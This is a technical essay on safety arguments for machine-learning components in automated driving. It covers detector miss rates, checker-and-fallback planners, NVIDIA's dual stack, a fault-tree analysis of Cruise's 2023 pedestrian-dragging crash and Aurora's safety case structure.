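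In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3 m/s before hitting a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the impact speed was 15.99 m/s, down from an initial 16 m/s. The log records no delay before braking, but firm braking from the start (7 m/s²) would have cut the impact speed to roughly 6 m/s, so the brakes probably took effect much later than logged. Both tests still count as passes because the requirement is to brake, not to avoid the collision.

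By the rule of three, fifty successful runs with pedestrians would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of encounters. Even this bound assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real encounters, but the team chose them to cover combinations of settings.

### Linking the detector's numbers to the car's safety

Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers generally can't measure risk directly on a model, so they have to use measures such as detection rates instead. The risk that SMIRK's 7% limit allows depends on how misses are spread across images. At 70 km/h, the car has about 2.6 seconds, or 26 images, between the four-second warning and the last moment at which firm braking would stop it in time. If misses were independent, the detector would almost never miss a person in all 26 images, but if it missed the same people in every image, the car could fail to brake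 in 7% of encounters and still meet the limit. SMIRK permanently ignores any object it rejects, which brings it closer to the second case, because one wrong rejection before braking starts can keep the car from braking at all in that encounter.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose an argument to connect the two levels. It starts from a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and assumes that the rest of the car works as designed. For each hazard scenario, engineers work out which series of errors could cause a crash, much as MoSAFE does for the leaves of its fault trees. The contribution of each scenario is then

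P(scenario) × P(error series, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both).

The total also needs an allowance for unlisted scenarios. Engineers split the middle factor by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowds, and calculate it from the detector's miss rate per image. They also have to show that no other series of errors could cause the crash.

In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, running the PointPillars lidar detector at ten frames a second. Losing track of the vehicle for five frames at the worst moment is enough to cause a crash. The tracker drops a vehicle only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55.

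| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes (upper limit) | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting the last row by the first gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres and count every dangerous series as a crash, which gives a probability limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, this limit allows one crash about every 125 hours.

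The measured miss rate was lower in crowded scenes, but they account for 89% of the calculated risk because 67 frames leave a wide margin of uncertainty. More test data from crowded streets might therefore lower the calculated risk considerably without any change to the detector.

The weak point is again the assumption of independence, here between missed frames. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for typical cars, but they acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, and that such cars need a separate formula. If the detector never recognised one stopped car in 1,000, that alone would contribute ten times the calculated probability per approach.

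For SMIRK, the same argument would need to include how often pedestrians step in front of cars on such roads, how long misses last, and how often the driver fails to brake. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) take a related approach. They use fault trees to divide a system-level target among components, then estimate a classifier's error rate with inputs weighted by how often they occur in use. Both methods give the detector's developers a reason for their target, which SMIRK's 93% lacks.

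### Reasons for doubt

A safety case can also list reasons its claims might be wrong, known as defeaters. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the London safety consultancy Adelard, include them in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as the 9% miss rate for the construction worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as test images that may not resemble real roads. Engineers can respond with more evidence, a simpler design or a narrower claim.

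Several defeaters in the Adelard templates apply directly to SMIRK.

| Defeater | How it applies to SMIRK |
|---|---|
| The simulation is not realistic enough | Every image is synthetic, and all pedestrians have the same radar signature |
| The data are not diverse enough | Five simple shapes represent everything that isn't a pedestrian |
| The tests miss critical situations | The team tested combinations of settings but did not search for the worst cases |
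| The sensor and its monitor are not independent | Both networks learned from the same set of images |
| An overzealous monitor makes the wider system unsafe | The OOD detector raises the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2% |
| The measurements don't reflect safety | No calculation links the limits to injuries |

In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues avoid using machine learning in the monitor, because a monitor needs stronger assurance than the sensor it checks. By that standard, the evidence for SMIRK's OOD detector is weak. The tests support the claim that it rejects cubes and pyramids, but not that it would reject a deer or a road sign. An early version that examined the whole image showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but could not detect the cubes and pyramids. The final version examines only the figure that the pedestrian detector reports, so it is not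 a general check that the car is still within its operational design domain.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating how much each defeater should reduce confidence is a research topic, and they expect engineers to rely on qualitative judgement in many cases.

### Limits the SMIRK team acknowledges

Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the simulated scenes contain only what is scripted, which particularly limits the non-pedestrian examples. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real car, and expect the data and deployment stages to change most. Their earlier work found that similar tests in two simulators can give considerably different results, so they recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing simulated with physical tests.

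Borg and colleagues also report that the industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. They accept that this weakens the work's validity. A manufacturer could hardly remove such a record, because someone has to take responsibility for a real safety case.

*PCICF* (2025), a framework for identifying and classifying pedestrian crossings, criticises SMIRK's images as unrepresentative of city junctions because they show only one person at a time. Its extended data set, MoreSMIRK, adds groups of up to three people. Extending the safety case to groups would take more than new images. For example, SMIRK's rule about rejected objects relies on the scene containing only one object, so with a group the software would also have to keep track of which person it had rejected.

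## Learned planners with a checker and a fallback

SMIRK's second network can reject a detection, and engineers use a similar check for planning. A learned planner proposes a trajectory (a path with a speed at each moment), a simpler checker tests it against fixed rules, and a fallback takes over if the checker rejects it. Engineers call this pattern doer-checker or monitor-actuator. Mobileye's Primary, Guardian, Fallback scheme is closely related, and Waymo's cars also validate a learned model's trajectories on board.

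The attraction is that nobody has to prove the planner safe. A dangerous proposal leads to a crash only if the checker accepts it or the fallback fails. For one encounter,

P(crash) = p × (q + (1 − q) × r),

where p is the probability that the planner proposes a dangerous trajectory, q the probability that the checker accepts it, and r the probability that the fallback fails after a rejection. If each is one in 1,000, the result is about two in a million.

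A safety case needs a separate claim for each part. The planner's proposals must be good enough that rejections are rare. The checker must catch nearly all dangerous trajectories in time, without rejecting many good ones. For the fallback, engineers must show that a safe manoeuvre still exists when the checker rejects a trajectory. They must also measure q on trajectories the planner actually gets wrong, because situations the planner handles badly may be hard for the checker too.

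### SafetyNet

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), from the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, tested this pattern on the streets of San Francisco. Their planner was a neural network that learned to imitate human drivers from 300 hours of recorded driving. Its inputs were the object list from the perception system, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the route.

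The checker applied three groups of rules to each trajectory:

- **Physical limits:** acceleration, curvature and steering had to stay within bounds taken from vehicle tests.
- **Traffic rules:** the car could not run a red light or stop sign, violate another driver's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collisions:** the trajectory could not overlap the predicted positions of other road users, and had to keep minimum distances from them.

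If a trajectory broke any rule, the software generated alternatives that followed the lane while holding speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these and chose the acceptable one closest to the rejected trajectory.

The researchers tested the planner with and without this layer in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With checker and fallback | Change |
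|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Passive behaviour means the car fell behind the human driver in the recording and was more than 5 m/s slower. Close calls may have decreased less than collisions because some avoided collisions became close calls.

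One collision every 217 miles would be intolerable on a real road, but the simulation probably exaggerates the rate. It counted any gap under 5 cm as a collision, and the other simulated vehicles could change their speed but not their path. However, it could also miss collisions, because its scenes were built from perception's recorded output and left out any object that perception had missed. The 95% reduction therefore applies only to planning errors.

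The system drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Even if the safety drivers never had to intervene, 150 miles would show only that failures are rarer than about one per 50 miles. The 7.9% figure is more informative because it means the fallback drives for nearly five minutes of every hour, so the safety argument needs evidence that the fallback itself drives well.

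Vitelli and colleagues found that the fallback kept simulated collisions low even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of data. They concluded that developers could safely deploy immature planners, but this goes too far because, with a poor planner, safety depends almost entirely on the checker and fallback. Most crashes would then need only one failure besides the planner's.

The checker also missed some dangerous situations. In one simulated case, the planner had taken the car close to the dividing line, which no rule forbade. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and it was too late for the fallback to restore a comfortable gap. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that try to avoid such situations. If another car might cut in, for example, the planner computes a response for each possibility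 and chooses an initial path that keeps both responses available. This helps only with possibilities that the planner includes.

### The shared object list

SafetyNet's planner and checker used the same perception output. If perception missed a pedestrian, the planner could propose a path that would hit the pedestrian, and the checker would find nothing wrong with it. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) points out that this weakness remains even if the planner has a formal proof, because the proof covers only the objects that perception reports.

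| First failure | What else must fail if both use one object list | What else must fail if the checker has its own perception |
|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes a path into a detected object | The checker or the fallback | The checker or the fallback |
| The planner's perception misses an object in the path | Nothing | The checker's perception or the fallback |

If perception misses the object in one in 10,000 encounters, the probability of a crash in the earlier example rises from two in a million to about 102 in a million. Making the planner ten times better would reduce that probability by less than 2%.

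Giving the checker a second perception system can reduce the larger term. As with Mobileye's channels, the gain depends on how many misses the two systems share. False detections by the second system can also make the checker reject good trajectories.

### Choosing between complete channels

Hanselaar and colleagues propose a driving system with several complete channels, each with its own perception and planner. Their Safety Shell checks every channel's trajectory against every channel's perception of the surroundings and estimates the risk at each future moment.

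If the Safety Shell finds an unacceptable risk on the current trajectory, it calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can continue before emergency braking would come too late. While plenty of time remains, the current channel keeps control and may correct itself. As the time runs down, the Safety Shell switches to another channel with a safe trajectory. It brakes hard only if no such channel exists and almost no time remains.

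In one simulation, the first channel wrongly placed a pedestrian far from the road, while the second predicted that he would step into it. The car had 1.6 seconds left before it would have to start emergency braking, and the Safety Shell was set to switch to the second channel when that time fell to 1.5 seconds. It switched a tenth of a second later, and the car continued safely. Uber's action suppression in Tempe also delayed braking, but the Safety Shell waits only while it calculates that the car can still stop.

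The researchers compared it with four other designs. The first had a single channel and no checker. The second had a checker with its own perception that could trigger a stop. In the third, the planner had to avoid whatever either of two perception systems reported. The fourth had a checker that used two extra perception systems and enforced RSS, the braking-distance rules developed at Mobileye. The table gives results at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. Availability is the share of runs in which the car reached its goal within a reasonable time.

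| Design | First channel misses an object: collisions / availability | First two channels miss it: collisions / availability | Ghost pedestrian in the lane: availability / peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | Not tested |
| Checker with own perception | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 8 m/s² |
| Planner uses both perceptions | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.6 m/s² |
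| RSS checker, three perceptions | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.2 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0.2 m/s² |

The ghost object, a false detection, was in the second channel, which a single-channel car doesn't have. It caused the simplest checker and the RSS checker to brake needlessly at full force, while the other designs let a normal planner steer around it. The effects of false alarms therefore depend as much on the fallback as on the checker's perception.

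The collision figures follow largely from how the researchers set up the tests. They inserted each error by hand and left the third channel working, so three channels were bound to do better when two failed. The tests didn't measure how often two or three channels would miss the same object on a real road. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no way to measure how different the channels are or how far their unknown weaknesses overlap. They also warn that in crowded places the channels might reject each other's trajectories until the car cannot move.

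### Monitors for perception itself

A less demanding approach is to monitor perception for signs that it is wrong. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues write in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions and are often designed on the assumption that its perception is correct. Newer monitors examine the perception network's input, internal activity or output. Many look for input unlike the training data, but this is an imperfect sign of error because a detector may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail in a familiar one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch.

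False alarms are a problem because errors are rare. Suppose perception makes a dangerous error in one of 10,000 scenes, and a monitor catches 90% of these errors but also raises an alarm in 1% of good scenes (invented figures). In 10,000 scenes it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. If every alarm triggered emergency braking, the monitor could easily cause more harm than it prevented. A simple lidar check that stops the car for every object would also raise false alarms, because it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle that is about to move away.

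The Connected Dependability Cage, from Clausthal University of Technology (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), uses two monitors and reserves its strongest response for the worst cases. The function monitor compares the object lists of several learned detectors. To limit false alarms, it checks only a zone around the car, set by speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one detector disagrees with the majority in that zone, the system leaves that detector's output out of the combined object list.

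An anomaly monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a perception path that doesn't use machine learning. This path groups lidar points that are close together and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and upright cylinders for pedestrians. It should be easier to analyse than a neural network, but the cylinder doesn't fit a person lying on the road.

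The researchers tested each monitor separately in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. In the first test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera detector reported a truck, the lidar detector reported no vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two detectors there was no majority, so the test could not show whether voting would pick the right detector.

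In the second test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and stopped the car. After the researchers retrained the detector on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This demonstrates the process for collecting new training data, but recognising a scene after training on it is little evidence that the detector would recognise people in other postures or places.

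Aslam and colleagues call the tests qualitative and report no false-alarm rate or availability. They have not yet tested the switch to the lidar path, which distinguishes their design from an emergency brake. They plan trials on public roads. This gap in evidence is typical of the field. Zheng and colleagues found that planners often have formal guarantees against physical hazards but mostly empirical evidence for handling unfamiliar scenes.

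### End-to-end networks

All these designs assume that perception produces an object list. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a trajectory without a list that the rest of the system has to use. Engineers then can't measure a miss rate, a position error and a prediction error and combine them in a fault tree. Some networks do produce an object list for diagnosis, but an accurate list doesn't prove that the trajectory depends on it.

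Engineers can still measure how often the network proposes a dangerous trajectory. That rate is a single leaf that replaces several branches of the fault tree, and testing it alone takes nearly as long as testing the whole car. Xinzhou Wu, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, told The Verge that it runs about five million tests a day for roughly ten new versions of the model (*Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute*, 2026). That is about half a million tests per version. If all of them passed and they were a random sample of real encounters, they would show only that the failure rate is below six in a million, whereas BMW's worked example allowed 0.5 in a million for a single hazard scenario.

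### NVIDIA's two stacks

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs two stacks (complete sets of driving software) in parallel. A learned, end-to-end stack does the core driving, and a conventional "classical safety stack" provides redundancy and guardrails. The CLA's system is Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it. On its product page, NVIDIA describes the classical stack as safety-certified perception and planning software. The learned stack runs Alpamayo, a model that combines camera images with language-based reasoning to choose driving actions.

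NVIDIA's executives have explained the switch between the two stacks in different ways. Wu said that software in the car compares the stacks' trajectories at every frame, and that the classical stack verifies that the learned one is safe. Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director of automotive software there, gave a similar account to the newsletter Driving Vision News (DVN, 2026). He called the classical stack a safety filter that checks trajectories it would never have produced itself.

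Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when the system is not very confident, TechInformed (2026) reported from the CES trade show. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the car picked the safer and more comfortable of two paths, usually the learned one.

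These accounts could describe parts of one mechanism, but they require different evidence. For a filter, the evidence must show that it rejects dangerous trajectories. For a switch based on confidence, it must also show that the system reports low confidence when it is wrong, and Ferreira and colleagues note that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. Choosing the more comfortable of two trajectories is safe only if both have already passed the filter.

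Herrtwich estimated that the classical stack filters out perhaps 2% of what the learned stack proposes, and expected this to fall to 0.2% within a few versions. He didn't say 2% of what. If he meant trajectories, and the learned stack proposes ten a second, the filter would reject one every five seconds on average. The rate could fall because the learned stack improved or because the filter became more permissive. How often the filter accepts a dangerous trajectory matters more for a safety case, and the rejection rate doesn't measure that.

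The dual stack therefore still depends on measurements of separate parts. If the learned network drives towards an object it has failed to register, the classical stack has to detect that object. Engineers need the classical stack's miss rate in those encounters, which may be much higher than its average. NVIDIA says that the design provides redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. But if both stacks process images from the same cameras, glare and dirty lenses affect both, however different their software. In the demonstration that RoboHorizon describes, both stacks ran on one chip and the car had no lidar.

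For Level 4, where the car drives without human supervision, NVIDIA adds hardware. Wu listed 14 cameras, seven radars and three lidars, compared with ten cameras, three radars and no lidar in the basic version. NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* describes two computers that let the car keep driving if one fails. NVIDIA also told S&P Global that its software contains tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors or corrupted data. These measures help more with faults than with performance insufficiencies.

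### The case for end-to-end driving and the reply

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that hand-written planners don't scale. Vitelli and colleagues, whose own planner still used an object list, write that engineers add and retune rules for each new situation, whereas a learned planner improves with more examples. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that a single model that generalises can serve many manufacturers and spread its cost among them.

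Speed is another advantage. Wu said that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds from sensor to trajectory, while NVIDIA's model takes less than 100. A car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in 200 milliseconds. Interfaces can also cause failures. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's track each time her label changed. An end-to-end network's planning need not depend on such a label, but the network may have an equivalent weakness that would be harder to find. Investigators could trace the Tempe error because the system had logged each label and predicted path.

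Engineers who want inspectable parts mainly argue that they can verify each one against a known standard. Wu made this argument for the classical stack and called the learned model a black box. Herrtwich rejected that term because NVIDIA selects its training data carefully, can trace it, and has released software, data and simulation tools. These releases help outsiders test the model, but knowing what a network learned from doesn't establish what it will do in a new scene. Wu said that people can ask the next version of the model about its driving, but he conceded that NVIDIA doesn't know exactly what the model is doing. The model's answers are therefore weak evidence for a safety case.

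NVIDIA says regulators want more than good performance, including proof that a robotaxi never operates outside the limits of its design. A classical stack can support that claim better than a learned one, but only if its checks don't fail together with the model. Herrtwich thinks moving from supervised driving to Level 4 is mainly a matter of safety architecture and redundancy, since the AI is much the same. In today's supervised cars, a driver who takes over to avoid a crash may be correcting a trajectory that both stacks got wrong. If NVIDIA records and analyses those takeovers, it could get the estimate of joint failures that an unsupervised version needs.

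## Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash in San Francisco, 2023

Switching to a fallback helps only if the fallback is safer than carrying on. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then began pulling over to clear the lane, a fallback known as a minimal risk manoeuvre, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

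In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data in a technical annex. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) pointed out that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The speeds and times are probably reliable because they come largely from the car's records, but Exponent's judgements about what the car could have avoided warrant more caution.

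### From the first collision to the final stop

At 9:29 pm, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. The robotaxi was empty and in the right-hand lane. On the far side of the junction, a woman walked into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

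The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk and starts to cross the robotaxi's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
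| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | – | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest with her legs under a rear tyre |

The car could have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres) while pulling over. It stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body resisted its motion and made the wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction.

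### Missed chances to slow down

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if its software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a system that responded only once she landed would have had to command braking instantly. The software did so half a second later, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

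The robotaxi was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before it hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own, not whether the Nissan might hit her. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because that collision came 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the robotaxi could have braked to avoid her. Exponent's case is stronger for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

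According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed for the pedestrian's safety, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken this rule. The prediction was correct, but the acceleration left less time to respond when she came back into the lane. A car needs about half as much distance to brake from 13.5 mph as from 18.4 mph.

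### How a frontal impact became a side impact

The robotaxi had correctly classified and tracked the woman for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Tracking became intermittent as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and the last correct classification came 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi's impact. The software still detected something in the space ahead, and it braked hard because it was designed to treat such an object as a possible person. Koopman counts this response among the things that went right.

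Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, a separate subsystem chose what the car should do next based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The subsystem treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect the response. Losing track of the pedestrian's position did affect it.

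The subsystem located an impact using object tracks from just before it. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, and the subsystem recorded a side impact.

The subsystem responded to the side impact with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there, but the lane edge was mislabelled on its map. The software therefore did not classify the position as a stopping place, and the car moved off after a twentieth of a second.

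Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The main problems were performance insufficiencies, as in Uber's Tempe crash, combined here with an error in the map.

### The fault tree

The published findings are enough to draw a fault tree for the top event "vehicle moves with a person underneath". An AND gate joins four inputs:

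- A person is under the car after a collision.
- The software chooses to pull over (OR gate).
  - It mistakes a frontal impact for a side impact.
  - The impact really is from the side, but the person ends up underneath.
- The software does not accept the car's position as a stopping place (OR gate).
  - The car is in another lane.
  - The car is in the outermost lane, but the map is wrong.
- Nothing keeps the car still (AND gate).
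  - Perception does not recognise the person underneath.
  - The car may move without approval from remote staff.
  - Nobody on board can stop it.

The tree has four minimal cut sets of six events each. The crash matches the one that contains the misjudged frontal impact and the map error. The map error mattered only because the car was already in the outermost lane. In an inner lane, the same response would have moved the car even with a correct map.

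The last two events were design decisions that held on every driverless trip, so they had a probability of one. With someone under the car, the software could still avoid the pull-over in three ways: by classifying the impact correctly, detecting the person, or accepting the car's position as a stopping place. The third was possible only in the outermost lane, and only if the map was right. The first two were both more likely to fail when the person was lying low and close to the car, so multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the risk.

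### Pulling over as a hazard

Pulling over reduces the chance that another vehicle will hit the stopped car or that the car will delay an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design, but the published investigation gives no reason for the design beyond the aim of reaching a "minimal risk condition". He notes that, despite its name, this term from SAE International's standard means only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and other options may carry less risk.

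Pulling over protects against being hit from behind, so in a fault tree for that hazard, its failure contributes to the top event. In the tree above, a successful pullover contributes to the top event, because the robotaxi would not have dragged her if it had stayed where it first stopped. The manoeuvre also depended on the object tracks that had just proved wrong, so it was least reliable in the situation that triggered it.

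Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the final stop was a second minimal risk manoeuvre, which interrupted the first. The second fallback therefore cut short the dragging that the first had caused. It worked because it relied on wheel speeds, which changed when the pedestrian's body obstructed the car, and did not need the software to recognise a person.

Koopman's main recommendation is that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who might be underneath. He thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified even if it blocks traffic. The wait could have been short here, since Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, by which time the car had already begun to pull over.

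However, remote approval would have its own error rate. One operator saw the woman flung onto the robotaxi's bonnet and heard the bumps, yet Cruise initially rated the crash as minor because of the centre's description. Koopman also argues that a safety driver on board would probably have prevented the dragging. That is plausible, although such a driver may not be paying attention, as happened in the Tempe crash.

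### A foreseeable situation

According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" when they first analysed the crash. Chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly described it as an extremely rare "edge case". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that a vehicle hitting a pedestrian and throwing them into another lane is quite foreseeable. Engineers may be unable to predict exactly where the person will land, but a hazard analysis should still lead them to reduce the risk, for example by slowing the car when a collision seems likely nearby.

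The public documents do not show whether Cruise considered and accepted this risk or never identified it. Either way, the analysis was inadequate, because the design let a car move after hitting what might be a person, even though the car could not reliably tell whether that person was underneath.

Cruise estimated the risk only after the crash. It spent three weeks reviewing past driving and running simulations, and concluded on 26 October that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance would be 39% if the true interval were 10 million miles, and 5% if it were 100 million. One event is weak evidence, but it fits the 10-million-mile estimate better.

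Even a rare scenario can use up a substantial part of a risk budget. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 7.7 per 10 million, including minor injuries. If this scenario alone caused one injury every 10 million miles, that would be 13% of the human rate.

### The recall and Cruise's position

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the driverless software in all 950 affected systems to update the collision detection subsystem. Cruise said that a car with the update would have remained stationary after the crash. It installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting service.

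Cruise's filing does not explain how the new version chooses its response, so it is unclear whether the car would also stay still after a real side impact that left someone underneath. The filing also does not describe any change to how the car approached pedestrians in crosswalks or responded to collisions in the next lane. The day after the crash, engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record.

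In its filing, Cruise called the crash a "singular incident" and said it was recalling the software "in an abundance of caution". The company had stressed from the start that the Nissan's driver caused the first collision. Quinn Emanuel agreed that the crash would not have happened without that driver, but said this was only part of the story. Koopman objects that the Nissan's driver had no part in starting the pull-over. The fault tree supports his objection. The Nissan helps to explain how the woman came to be under the robotaxi, but the other five events in the cut set concern Cruise's software, map and operating decisions.

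Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that by January 2024 Cruise was calling itself "profoundly remorseful". The day after the crash, its staff had tried to show regulators a full video, but connection problems interrupted it and the staff did not point out the dragging. Partly because of this omission, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

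NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the collision. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise had ceased operations.

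## Aurora's safety case for driverless trucks and the rules that require one

Aurora Innovation hauls freight across the southern United States in trucks that drive themselves on highways. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) and cruises at 65 mph (105 km/h), so stopping in its lane is often dangerous, though it was the right choice for Cruise's car after its collision. Aurora published the outline of its safety case in 2021, four years before it began driverless service. The case covers the whole vehicle and the company that runs it, rather than one learned component as SMIRK's does.

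### One claim and five branches

The argument starts from the claim that "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five narrower claims, numbered G1 to G5, and has published the top four levels of the structure. The table adds the number of claims in each branch, which Aurora's chief safety officer gave in a talk at MIT (Beuse (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*).

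| Branch | What Aurora claims | Claims | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works | 239 | Simulation, track and road tests |
| G2 Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe despite faults and failures | 45 | Tests with artificial faults |
| G3 Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and resolves every identified problem that poses an unreasonable risk | 57 | Trends in safety data |
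| G4 Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 | Analyses of cyberattacks |
| G5 Trustworthy | The company deserves trust | 40 | Policies and audits |

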